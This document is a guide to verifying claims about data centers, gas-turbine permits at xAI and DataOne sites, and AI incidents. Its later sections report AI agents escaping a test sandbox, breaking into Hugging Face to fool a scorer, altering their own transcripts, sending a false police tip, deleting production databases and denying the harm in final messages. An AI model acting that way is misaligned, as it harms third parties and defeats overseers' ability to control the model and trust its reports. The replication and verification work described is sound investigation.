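A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat but could fit in a building of 2,000 square meters. It would probably need a row of cooling towers, which would look unusual beside such a small building. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

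A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents (about 1 MW) could use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 H100-equivalents could fit in a 12-meter container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units.

The evidence for a cutoff near 10 MW is thin. It comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that this result does not establish the smallest data center that anyone could detect.

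As chips become more efficient, more computing capacity will also fit below that cutoff. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for the fifth Omaha building, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 2 MW.

### What stays invisible

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power and AI policy, argued in late 2024 that it is difficult to determine the number, type or power consumption of chips from satellite images.

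The Federation agrees that satellites can't see chips or other indoor hardware, but says images can still verify construction independently of the company and support broad estimates of capacity. It describes Epoch AI's method as rigorous, but treats the results as approximations of capacity, not measurements of a site's energy use. The study's author helped annotate images for Epoch AI's database, so the praise isn't independent.

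The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Heim and Pilz asked whether images can measure computing power, while the Federation mostly defends a more modest use for them. Epoch AI's later work weakens Heim and Pilz's doubts about estimating electrical power, since an estimate that is usually within a factor of 1.4 is accurate enough to expose a badly wrong gigawatt claim. But their doubts about chips still stand, because Omaha's identical buildings could contain 40,000 or 400,000 H100-equivalents with no difference visible from outside.

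Cooling equipment also doesn't reliably show whether a building contains AI chips. Some of the newest AI chips need liquid cooling, which might look different from outside, but Scher and Thiergart note that some H100s use air cooling. They expect that a government could hide the difference relatively easily.

A site's steady electricity use also doesn't prove that it is a data center, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chip factories draw power steadily day and night, as data centers do. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW.

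Images also cannot show who is using the chips, because the fans look the same whoever rents the computers. Identifying the users usually takes a contract, a company announcement or a securities filing. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's AI arm as users of Colossus 2. For Omaha, it names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative.

The purpose of the computing is even harder to establish. A company could use the same chips to train a new model one week and to answer customers' questions the next. The two kinds of work may draw different amounts of power, but the number of cooling units would stay the same.

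## Checking what equipment is running and whether it has a permit

Cooling equipment indicates a data center's size, but which machines are running and whether they are legal often matters more to people who live nearby. Some companies build data centers faster than they can connect them to the grid, so they burn gas on site. Companies plan to build dedicated gas plants for nearly 60 US data centers, according to research by Cleanview cited in Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'*.

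To show that a company is running equipment without a permit it needs, an investigator has to establish three things:

- **The equipment is there.** A sharp photograph from a plane, drone or satellite is usually enough to count turbines, provided nothing hides them.
- **It is running.** A thermal image can show this, and so can maintenance logs or the operator's own reports to a regulator.
- **The law requires a permit that the company doesn't have.** This takes permit records and often legal analysis, because the company may say that an exemption applies.

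Equipment can also be illegal while it is switched off, because the US Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before it starts building a major source of pollution. Evidence that the equipment is running still matters, because it pollutes the air only when it runs.

### What a thermal image can miss

A thermal camera records infrared radiation, which all surfaces give off more of as they get hotter. A gas turbine's exhaust leaves at several hundred degrees Celsius, so a running turbine's stack looks much hotter in a thermal image than an idle one's. The two may look the same in an ordinary photograph because burning natural gas makes little visible smoke.

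Thermal images can mislead in several ways:

- A turbine that has just stopped stays hot for a while, so it may look as if it is still running.
- Sunlight heats metal roofs and casings. This is a bigger problem for small generators inside enclosures than for turbine stacks, which get much hotter than sunlight could make them.
- Shiny metal gives off little infrared and reflects radiation from its surroundings, so it can look cooler or hotter than it is.
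- One machine may hide another's hot stack from the camera.
- The software usually chooses colors to fit the hottest and coldest parts of the scene, so a bright color doesn't mean any particular temperature unless the image has a scale.

A second pass an hour or two later helps show whether a turbine is still running, because one that has stopped will have cooled. But even a perfect thermal image can't show how long a machine has been running or how much pollution it emits. Free satellite images can't replace a flight. Landsat, the US government's satellite program, records heat in pixels 100 meters wide, which is too coarse to separate neighboring turbines.

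### Memphis: 35 turbines, 15 or 33

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened its first Colossus data center in South Memphis in June 2024 and powered it with gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposed the turbines, arranged a flight over the site with SouthWings. Photographs from 31 March 2025 showed 35 turbines. The group's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025), published on 9 April, gave the count and put their combined capacity at 422 MW, about the same as a public gas power plant in nearby Brownsville.

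Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, then said xAI had told him it was operating only 15 of the 35 turbines. Days later, the Southern Environmental Law Center and SouthWings flew over again with a thermal camera. The images showed 33 of the turbines giving off significant heat, according to the law center's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* (2025).

This is strong evidence that far more than 15 turbines were running on the day of the second flight. It is slightly weaker evidence that the company's statement was false when Young repeated it, because xAI could have started more turbines in the days between then and the flight. Someone relaying the statement may also have confused the number of turbines running with the 15 for which xAI had applied for a permit.

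Sources disagree about whether xAI already had that permit. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI "was offered permits" for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, and that the 35 turbines clearly violated this allowance. The Southern Environmental Law Center said in April 2025 that the site had no air permit and that an application was pending.

The dates of the permit process support the law center's account. The Shelby County Health Department held a public hearing on a draft permit in April 2025, and in early May it still expected to need several weeks to decide. The county approved the 15 turbines in July. In April, then, all 35 turbines lacked a permit, both the 15 in xAI's application and the 20 it left out. The law center was campaigning against the permit, so the health department's permit file would be the best evidence.

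Running the turbines without a permit was illegal only if they needed one. County officials maintained that they didn't, although the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had long held that such turbines do, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*. According to the unsigned wiki page *Primary documents*, the county's theory was that large turbines are "nonroad engines", which federal law regulates separately from power plants.

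On 1 May 2025, xAI began receiving 150 MW from a new substation. The Greater Memphis Chamber announced in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) that about half of the operating turbines would stay until a second substation was ready in the fall, and then serve only as backup.

Why xAI removed the others is less clear. The Federation of American Scientists says xAI began dismantling them after public complaints. *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*, a statement from the Democratic senator Sheldon Whitehouse published by the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, says xAI removed them only after it had the permit for 15. Dated photographs from May, June and July 2025 could show when xAI removed the turbines, though not why.

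### What 12 turbines in October showed

The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 turbines at the Memphis site in a satellite image from 19 October 2025. It concluded that xAI was operating fewer than the 15 its permit allowed, and that the image "proves" the company had changed its behavior.

The image directly shows only that 12 turbines were visible at the site when the satellite passed over. That is far fewer than the 35 in spring, which is good evidence that xAI had removed many of them. But an ordinary satellite image can't show whether the remaining 12 were running or met the permit's other conditions. Those conditions include limits on four pollutants and a requirement for selective catalytic reduction, which removes most of the nitrogen oxides from exhaust.

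One image also gives little evidence about other days. Seeing 16 turbines would have shown that xAI was over the limit that day, but a count of 12 doesn't show that it stayed within the limit for the rest of the month. If a company breaks its limit on one day in ten, an image from a random day has a 90% chance of missing the violation, and an investigator would need 29 such images for a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The Federation itself says satellite images are better for tracking construction than for monitoring a site once it is operating.

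The count also covered only one site. On 31 October, 12 days later, an aerial photograph showed 18 xAI turbines less than ten miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, and none of them had a permit.

### Southaven: counting the turbines

The Southaven turbines power Colossus 2, which is just across the state line in Memphis. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech over them. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) combines aerial and satellite photographs with emails that xAI's consultants sent to the state regulator. The NAACP updated the count in May in its *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). According to Gizmodo's *xAI Got Sued Over Its Gas Turbines*, the regulator later gave a still higher number. Together with Floodlight's drone footage, these sources give the following history:

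| Date | Turbines on site | Evidence that they were running |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2025 | 3 | None |
| 31 October 2025 | 18 | At least 9 hot in a thermal image |
| 11 December 2025 | 18, with 9 more on the way | Consultants said all 18 were operational |
| Late January 2026 | 27 | 15 running in thermal drone footage |
| 14 April 2026 | 33 | None |
| Early May 2026 | 46 | None |

The NAACP's brief says xAI had built 18 turbines by the end of August 2025, but an email quoted in the NAACP's complaint shows the eighteenth still hadn't arrived on 10 September. The email is better evidence because the consultants wrote it at the time.

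A single flight can easily underestimate how many turbines a site uses. The October thermal image showed at least nine turbines running. Five days later, the consultants told the regulator that 17 of the site's 18 turbines, all the units of its two main models, were operating. The consultants may have meant that these turbines were in service, not that all of them were running at every moment. Someone with only the thermal image might have concluded that half the turbines were spare.

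Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, flew its thermal drone in late January 2026 and had several experts examine the images. It counted 15 running turbines. This fits the consultants' reports that the nine newest turbines would not run until they had pollution controls, which left 18 that could. But the count doesn't prove that the nine were idle. To test that, an investigator would have to identify each hot turbine and check whether it was one of the nine.

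Photographs can help with this check because selective catalytic reduction requires a large, boxy exhaust duct and a stack at least as tall as a three-story building. The NAACP says that as of 8 January 2026, xAI had still not finished installing the system on all the turbines meant to have it.

Most of the people who collected these images had a stake in the dispute. The Southern Environmental Law Center represents the NAACP in court, and SouthWings took the October photographs. The consultants' emails are valuable because they come from xAI's own side and confirm much of what the photographs show. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, also represents the NAACP. Its *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* uses Floodlight's thermal footage, so it doesn't add a second source.

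### Whether the turbines needed a permit

The main dispute in Southaven is whether the law requires permits for xAI's turbines. In July 2025, before the first ones arrived, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines would be exempt. It called them "mobile" because each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary" because each would be on the site for less than 12 months.

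On 15 January 2026, the EPA reaffirmed in a final rule that turbines like these need permits. After its flight later that month, Floodlight asked everyone involved for comment. xAI did not reply. Mississippi's regulator said the federal rule had not changed the exemption under state law, and the EPA referred questions about permits to local authorities.

The NAACP disputes both grounds for the exemption. Mississippi's rules exempt mobile sources, but federal regulations limit that term to vehicles and certain engines. They exclude turbines above a certain size, even those on trailers, and the NAACP says all of xAI's turbines exceed that size. It also says the rules contain no exemption for temporary equipment.

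Photographs and manufacturers' data can also help show whether turbines legally count as mobile. One of the models at Southaven is almost 100 feet (30 meters) long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds (about 90 metric tons). The turbines stand on concrete pads and are connected to gas pipes, electrical lines and transformers. These details make it harder to argue that the turbines are mobile, although a photograph can't show how long a company plans to keep them there.

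Green Building Law Update's *Why xAI Is Likely to Prevail in NAACP Data Center Lawsuit* (2026) sides with xAI. It describes the turbines as mobile units for short-term use until the data center has a grid connection, and says the NAACP left out important regulatory context.

If the law treats the turbines as stationary, counting them is enough to show that they are a major source of pollution. The threshold is 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, based on what a plant could emit rather than what it has emitted. The NAACP calculates that 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times the threshold. Even if that estimate were three times too high, the plant would still exceed the threshold.

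A permit can also be mistaken for approval of equipment it doesn't cover. On 11 March 2026, Mississippi gave MZX Tech a permit for 41 turbines at the same address, but the NAACP says it covers turbines that xAI planned to install later, not the ones already running. To check this, an investigator would have to compare the models and pollution controls listed in the permit with those on the site.

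### What the regulators and the court did

Neither regulator stopped the turbines. Whitehouse complained in April 2026 that the EPA had taken no action and asked the agency to explain its enforcement plans. By early May, xAI had installed another 19 turbines, according to Mississippi's regulator.

In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, the US Department of Justice then asked the court to let it join the lawsuit and dismiss it, citing national security and the military's use of Grok, xAI's chatbot. On 19 October 2026, Judge Debra Brown let the department join but ruled that it could not end the case on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

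On 30 October, Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that the judge ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources. xAI had argued that it relied on the regulator's letter. Brown accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but said the court did not have to follow that view. SpaceX has not commented publicly on the ruling.

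The decision removes one of xAI's main defenses but doesn't establish that xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). The court also did not test the photographs, because at this stage a US court generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. If the NAACP wins, xAI could face a penalty of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one violation that lasted a year.

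News reports about the ruling gave different turbine counts. CNBC reported 27 in Southaven, while TechCrunch quoted the Southern Environmental Law Center as saying xAI had run at least 35 "at the Colossus site". The figure of 35 is probably the 2025 count from Memphis. xAI uses the name Colossus for several sites, so an investigator should record the address and date with every count.

### Vineland: 62 generators and a fine

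In August 2026, Floodlight used the same method at DataOne's data center in Vineland, New Jersey, where half the chillers had still been missing in December 2025. Thermal drone images showed at least 45 of the site's 62 gas generators running. The file name of one image gives the time as 11:31 on 18 August. If the drone's clock was set to local time, the sun had been heating the generators for hours, so other evidence that they were running was especially important.

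Inspectors from New Jersey's Department of Environmental Protection visited the Vineland data center on 29 July and observed 62 generators installed and operating without permits, according to *New Jersey Fines Vineland Data Center $1.07 Million for Air Pollution Violations* (2026), a report on the governor's announcement. The department also told Floodlight that it had issued no permits for power generators at the site and had no applications under review. The regulator's confirmation is much stronger evidence that no permit exists than a search of permit records that finds nothing, because the investigator may have searched under the wrong company name.

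DataOne had applied for a permit earlier, but for more than 30 large gas engines of a different kind. It withdrew that application in May 2026, after the state found deficiencies in it. It decided to use fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. The generators were meant to power the site until the fuel cells were ready. When Floodlight asked about the generators, DataOne said only that it was committed to meeting all environmental and permitting requirements.

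It is unclear when DataOne began using the generators. According to Floodlight, maintenance logs suggest that the first ones started in October 2025. But the state says they were not there when its inspectors visited that December. Companies often rent generators and move them between sites, so the logs may include work at an earlier location. The inspectors may also have missed some machines.

One couple living nearby has complained about a constant hum since November, which fits the earlier date, but chillers and construction equipment also make noise. The satellite image from 15 December that Knuhtsen and colleagues used to check the site's chillers might help settle the question.

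On 22 September, New Jersey fined DataOne $1.07 million, the state's largest fine against a data center. The company had 45 days, until about 6 November, to obtain permits or shut the generators down, and could keep running them in the meantime. It could also appeal. DataOne told Simon that it disagreed with the state's findings about the temporary generators but would apply for permits (*New Jersey says DataOne’s 62 generators are illegal*, 2026).

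Floodlight publicized the generators, but its footage may not have caused the fine. Hayes (2026) reports in *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility* that the penalty stems from the state's July inspection, about three weeks before the drone flight. Publicity may still have made the state act sooner or impose a larger fine. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, told Floodlight before the fine that the company should stop the generators immediately. After reading the order, he said DataOne was probably relieved that it could continue.

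### Other signs that a site is running

A drone records a generator for only a few minutes, but neighbors may hear it every night, so noise can show that machines are running between flights. Neighbors usually can't tell how many machines are running, or whether they are hearing generators or cooling fans. Dated complaints from several homes, or an inspector's sound measurements, would be stronger evidence than one person's memory.

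To check whether data halls are running, Epoch AI looks for moving fans and parked cars, as it did at Huawei's Horinger campus. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* calls the combination strong evidence that two of Meta's buildings are operational. The fans are better evidence than the cars because they suggest that equipment inside is giving off heat. The Federation of American Scientists considers vehicles alone a weak sign of activity, since they show only that there are probably people on site, who may still be building it.

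## Checking whether a reported AI incident happened and what caused it

Gas turbines stay on a site for months, so an investigator who misses them one day can fly over again the next. An AI incident may be over in minutes, and most of the evidence is usually in private logs. A report that "an AI agent deleted a company's database" also contains three separate claims:

- **The event occurred.** The database is gone. The company can confirm this, and its customers may notice too.
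- **An AI system was involved.** An agent was working on the database when it disappeared. Showing this usually takes access logs or an admission from whoever ran the agent.
- **The AI's action caused the harm.** The agent gave the command that deleted the data, which would otherwise have survived. Showing this takes a record of the agent's commands, and sometimes an experiment.

People may agree that an incident happened but dispute its cause. Bollinger and colleagues attribute the December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services to a coding agent that deleted and rebuilt a live system. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an Amazon statement denying that the AI tool took the service down, and a news report that Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Both explanations could be partly right, since an agent could delete the system only if the access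 controls allowed it.

### What incident databases establish

The AI Incident Database is a public archive whose editors collect news articles, court filings and other documents about harm involving AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not independently judge every factual claim. An entry therefore shows that someone publicly alleged the harm and where they alleged it. It may also link to good evidence, but readers have to open the attached documents to find out.

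Editors test for causation by asking whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. They answer from the documents, without an experiment or access to logs, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much the AI contributed to the harm. Atherton and McGregor warn that calling a system "implicated" does not mean that it was solely responsible or that anyone has proved a technical defect.

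The wording of an entry is a clue to how strong the evidence is. Editors use "allegedly" or "reportedly" for claims in a lawsuit or an unconfirmed article, and state the event as fact if the company has admitted it or a court has ruled on it. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they should revise the entry and may remove it. Anyone who cites an entry should therefore note the date they read it.

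The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI incidents monitor that automatically finds news articles and groups them by event. It can cover far more articles than human editors could, but a large group of articles shows only that many outlets ran the story, and they may all have copied the same mistake.

Incident counts are a poor way to compare companies or databases. Wang and colleagues built a catalog of incidents involving AI agents and selected 199 for closer study. Only 72 of these caused harm in real use. Another 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products, and the AI Incident Database would normally class a demonstration that harmed nobody as an "issue" rather than an incident. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of the catalog's incidents and OpenAI's in 50, the two highest counts of any company. But both companies have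 many users, and both counts include incidents from tests that the companies disclosed themselves, so a company that published nothing would look safer.

### Tracing a report to its primary source

To check a news story about an incident, an investigator follows its claims back through each source to someone with direct knowledge. Atherton and McGregor prefer a public document that directly establishes the event, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company's own disclosure, followed by an independent report with clear sourcing. They accept a firsthand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and can be preserved or corroborated, but advise against using screenshots whose origin can't be traced.

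Sources close to an event can be biased. A company knows what its own systems did, but it may have reasons to play down its responsibility. A victim may also see the cause differently from the people who later catalog the event. For example, Wang and colleagues write that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ran a command that removed the production systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community for learning about data. The primary source is a blog post by Alexey Grigorev, who runs the community. He presents the deletion as his own action in the title, which begins "How I Dropped Our Production Database".

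Wang and colleagues also measured how well incident records match their primary sources. They used AI agents to collect 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Other agents then compared each record with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's post-mortem, a security advisory or the victim's account:

| Result | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as recorded | 168 | 66% |
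| Confirmed after a correction | 76 | 30% |
| Contradicted by the source | 2 | 1% |
| Still unconfirmed | 7 | 3% |

Most corrections concerned a number, a date or the name of a model. Some of the mistakes may have come from the agents that wrote the records, so the 30% is not an error rate for journalists. An investigator who copies details from a secondhand account should still expect some of them to be wrong.

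The two-thirds of records that needed no correction are also less certain than "confirmed" suggests. A record was confirmed if it matched its best source, which may be a company's account of its own failure. AI models did most of the checking, and a person decided only the cases in which no agent could confirm a source. Of the 199 incidents in the closer study, 29 are supported only by news reports.

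One of the two contradicted records concerned *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show. In October 2026 the finished edit of a whole season disappeared weeks before its premiere. An early Tom's Hardware headline was *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. By 14 October other reporters were treating the cause as disputed, as in Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026). The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error and a failed backup, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026). The show needed a complete re-edit, which delayed it until 2027. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4 denied a rogue agent had deleted the footage from its server.

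Everyone agrees that the edit was lost, but whether AI was involved is disputed. TV4's account is the best available evidence because the broadcaster investigated the loss and Tom's Hardware did not, though the server's access logs would be better. TV4 might prefer to avoid a story about an agent it failed to supervise, but it was also embarrassing to admit that its staff and its backup had both failed.

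### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most widely covered incident in Wang and colleagues' catalog is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Several organizations published accounts of it, so outsiders can see how the evidence accumulated.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that an intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the secret keys and passwords that give access to a system. The company had logged more than 17,000 events and reported the intrusion to the police. The disclosure was good evidence that an intrusion had occurred, since few companies would invent one.

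Hugging Face also said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack, although it did not know which model the system used. At that point, the company was inferring AI involvement from the intruder's behavior, which included many thousands of actions across a swarm of short-lived computing environments. Human attackers with good automation might have left a similar pattern.

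Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The models had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking skills. An admission like this is strong evidence because it damages the company that makes it, and because OpenAI had its own logs of what the models did.

The two companies had compared their evidence the day before. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account on an outside service that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. It had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The companies had found this matching evidence separately, so a coincidence is very unlikely. This account comes from OpenAI, but Hugging Face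 could have contradicted it.

In their first public accounts, OpenAI emphasized stolen credentials and Hugging Face emphasized a malicious dataset. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* called these attack paths "materially different". The technical report includes both, so each company had probably described the part it could see best.

In late July, Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction of the attack. It covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents used as a base, and matched the logged actions to its own platform logs.

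That match matters because agents can falsify their own records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it assessed, though only on a small scale. An agent could have altered its own log on the outside machine, but making matching changes to Hugging Face's logs would have been much harder.

Statements from other companies added some details. Modal Labs, a cloud company, said the agents had also reached its systems. Hugging Face then clarified that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The agents had used a program that one of Modal's customers had left open to the internet.

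The agents got out of OpenAI's test environment through Artifactory, which is made by JFrog. Willison (2026) pointed out that JFrog's release notes for a new version of Artifactory list eight security flaws credited to OpenAI. Anyone can save these notes, which are public and come from a third party. They show that OpenAI reported flaws in Artifactory, but not that the agents used them to escape.

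### What outsiders could confirm

OpenAI also let outside researchers examine part of its evidence. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days in total at OpenAI and described their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged.

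Their review was independent only up to a point:

- OpenAI chose the period they could examine and supplied the data.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. METR says that it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.
- There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.
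- They did not check OpenAI's own report, which they had not seen before publication.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It says it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

Primary sources matter even for small details, such as the period the reviewers could examine. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had asked for a review of 7–13 July only. A footnote in METR's report gives the period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.

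The evidence for different parts of the story varies a great deal:

| Claim | Main evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's logs and OpenAI's admission | Both companies, separately |
| OpenAI's agents did it | The matching credentials, outside account and server name | Both companies |
| Agents used a Modal customer's program | Statements by Modal, Hugging Face and OpenAI | All three companies |
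| Artifactory had flaws that OpenAI reported | JFrog's release notes | Anyone |
| The agents attacked in order to cheat on a test | The agents' transcripts and messages | OpenAI, METR and Redwood |
| OpenAI's customer data was unaffected | OpenAI's statement | OpenAI and its advisers |

Without the companies' help, outsiders could check little more than the release notes and whether the companies' statements agreed with each other. Some evidence was briefly public because the agents published results in open repositories on Hugging Face and stored files in the account on the outside service. OpenAI later had the publicly accessible files in that account preserved and removed. Anyone who had saved and timestamped the files before then would have had evidence that didn't depend on either company.

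Only OpenAI could reveal how early it had warnings. Its technical report discloses that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, before the Hugging Face intrusion. Staff traced the activity to a run of the same hacking test, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The 21 July admission did not mention this.

The agents' exact motive is still disputed. OpenAI describes an attempt to steal solutions to the test, and Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion. METR found that the agents could already produce valid answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR's explanation is probably better supported than Hugging Face's, because METR drew on the agents' own reasoning while Hugging Face inferred the motive from their actions. But OpenAI had the transcripts METR used and many more, and outsiders can't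 read them to decide between OpenAI's explanation and METR's.

### A false tip to the police

Sometimes the recipient of an AI system's action can confirm that it happened. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip ended up in spam.

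The police could look for the tip in their own records and compare its text and arrival time with what Anthropic told them. They treated the incident as real, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. A reporter could also file a public records request for the tip, though police often withhold material from open murder cases.

The police records could show that a false tip arrived, but probably not that an AI wrote it, since a web form looks much the same whoever fills it in. Anthropic's logs could show that Claude sent the tip. Together, the two records support the story much better than either would alone. However, the police might never have looked if Anthropic had not told them.

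Governments can demand records that reporters can't. In September 2026, Australia opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals, including one for statistics from Medicare, its public health insurance system.

### Rebuilding an incident without the suspected cause

Logs can show that an agent deleted a database, but not always why. The agent may have been careless, may have misunderstood the task, or may have had access that nobody should have given it. Wang and colleagues test such explanations by rebuilding the incident twice, once with the suspected cause, which they call the hazard, and once without it. The second version is a matched control, a copy that differs only in lacking the hazard. The effect of the hazard is

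effect = P(harm | hazard) − P(harm | no hazard)

where P(harm | hazard) is the probability that a session with the hazard ends in harm. The researchers put the hazard in or leave it out themselves, so a difference between the two versions can't come from some other feature of the companies where such hazards usually occur.

The main example is from July 2025, when a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted the production database (the one a live service uses) of SaaStr, a software business community. The user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The suspected cause was that the agent's development work shared a database with the live site.

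The test has five steps:

1. The researchers write the report as a causal claim. An agent has to fix a broken search in a demonstration app during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. It runs the app's tests, which wipe the live data.
2. They build this setting offline, with 1,206 invented records in the production database. The tests recreate one of its tables, so running them deletes those records.
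3. They make a control in which the tests use a temporary database. The task and instructions stay the same.
4. Models work on the task repeatedly in both versions.
5. After each session, a program checks whether the records are still there.

The last step is necessary because an agent's account is unreliable. In the full study, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final messages omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. An investigator should be just as wary of a chatbot's explanation of a real incident.

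AI agents also did most of the building, so Wang and colleagues checked the agents' work. A scripted reckless agent had to cause harm in the version with the hazard but not in the control. A program compared the files, tools and instructions of the two versions. A model from a different company looked for any rule, hint or pressure that the original report did not mention, since these could change what an agent did.

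In the Replit test, current models deleted the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The estimated effect is therefore

0.5 − 0 = 0.5

With so few control sessions, this is only a rough estimate. If the true rate of harm in the control were 10%, there would still be about a 21% chance of seeing no harm in 15 sessions. But if 7 of 15 sessions with the hazard ended in harm and none of 15 control sessions did, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 0.3% of the time.

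The average also combines very different results across models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna kept the records in all 60 of its repeated sessions with the shared database, so its estimated effect is zero. GPT-5.6-sol kept them in all three of its sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted them in one of three. Most of the harm therefore probably came from the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

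### How often the harm came back

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents, at a cost of $3.28 each, and tested five current models. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. For GPT-5.6-luna, which had the lowest rate, the calculation is:

64 / 357 − 1 / 549 = 17.9% − 0.2% = 17.7 percentage points

The study's headline result is that 89% of the replications reproduced the reported harm. A replication counts as a success if a single session with the hazard ends in harm, and many succeeded only after extra attempts:

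| Outcome | Replications |
|---|---|
| Harm from at least one of the five current models in the main runs | 57 |
| Harm only from older or weaker models | 23 |
| Harm only in later rounds, mostly after changes to the replication | 16 |
| No harm | 12 |

At least one of the five current models reproduced the harm in 53% of the replications in the main runs. In 32 replications, the difference from the control was statistically significant. Later rounds made only limited changes, such as giving the agent more time or restoring a detail from the original report, and the controls received the same changes. But the researchers kept trying until a replication worked or they ran out of permitted changes, so the 89% measures how often they could eventually make the harm happen, not how likely it is in ordinary use.

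The results also depend on who builds the replication. When a different AI model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first replications, the two versions matched in only 6 cases on whether the harm recurred. Each version had a few sessions, so some of the mismatches could be chance. Still, one replication is weak evidence about an incident, so an investigator should want a second team to build another.

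### Why a replication can't show what happened originally

A successful replication shows that adding the suspected cause to the rebuilt setting leads some models to do the damage, but it doesn't show that the same thing caused the original event.

To test the Swedish television case, researchers could build a fake production server, give an agent access to it and ask the agent to free up space. The experiment would be sound, but even if some models deleted the finished season and none did so in a control where it was stored elsewhere, the result would not show that TV4 was wrong to blame a person. Wang and colleagues avoided drawing that kind of conclusion by checking the incident's sources before deciding what to rebuild.

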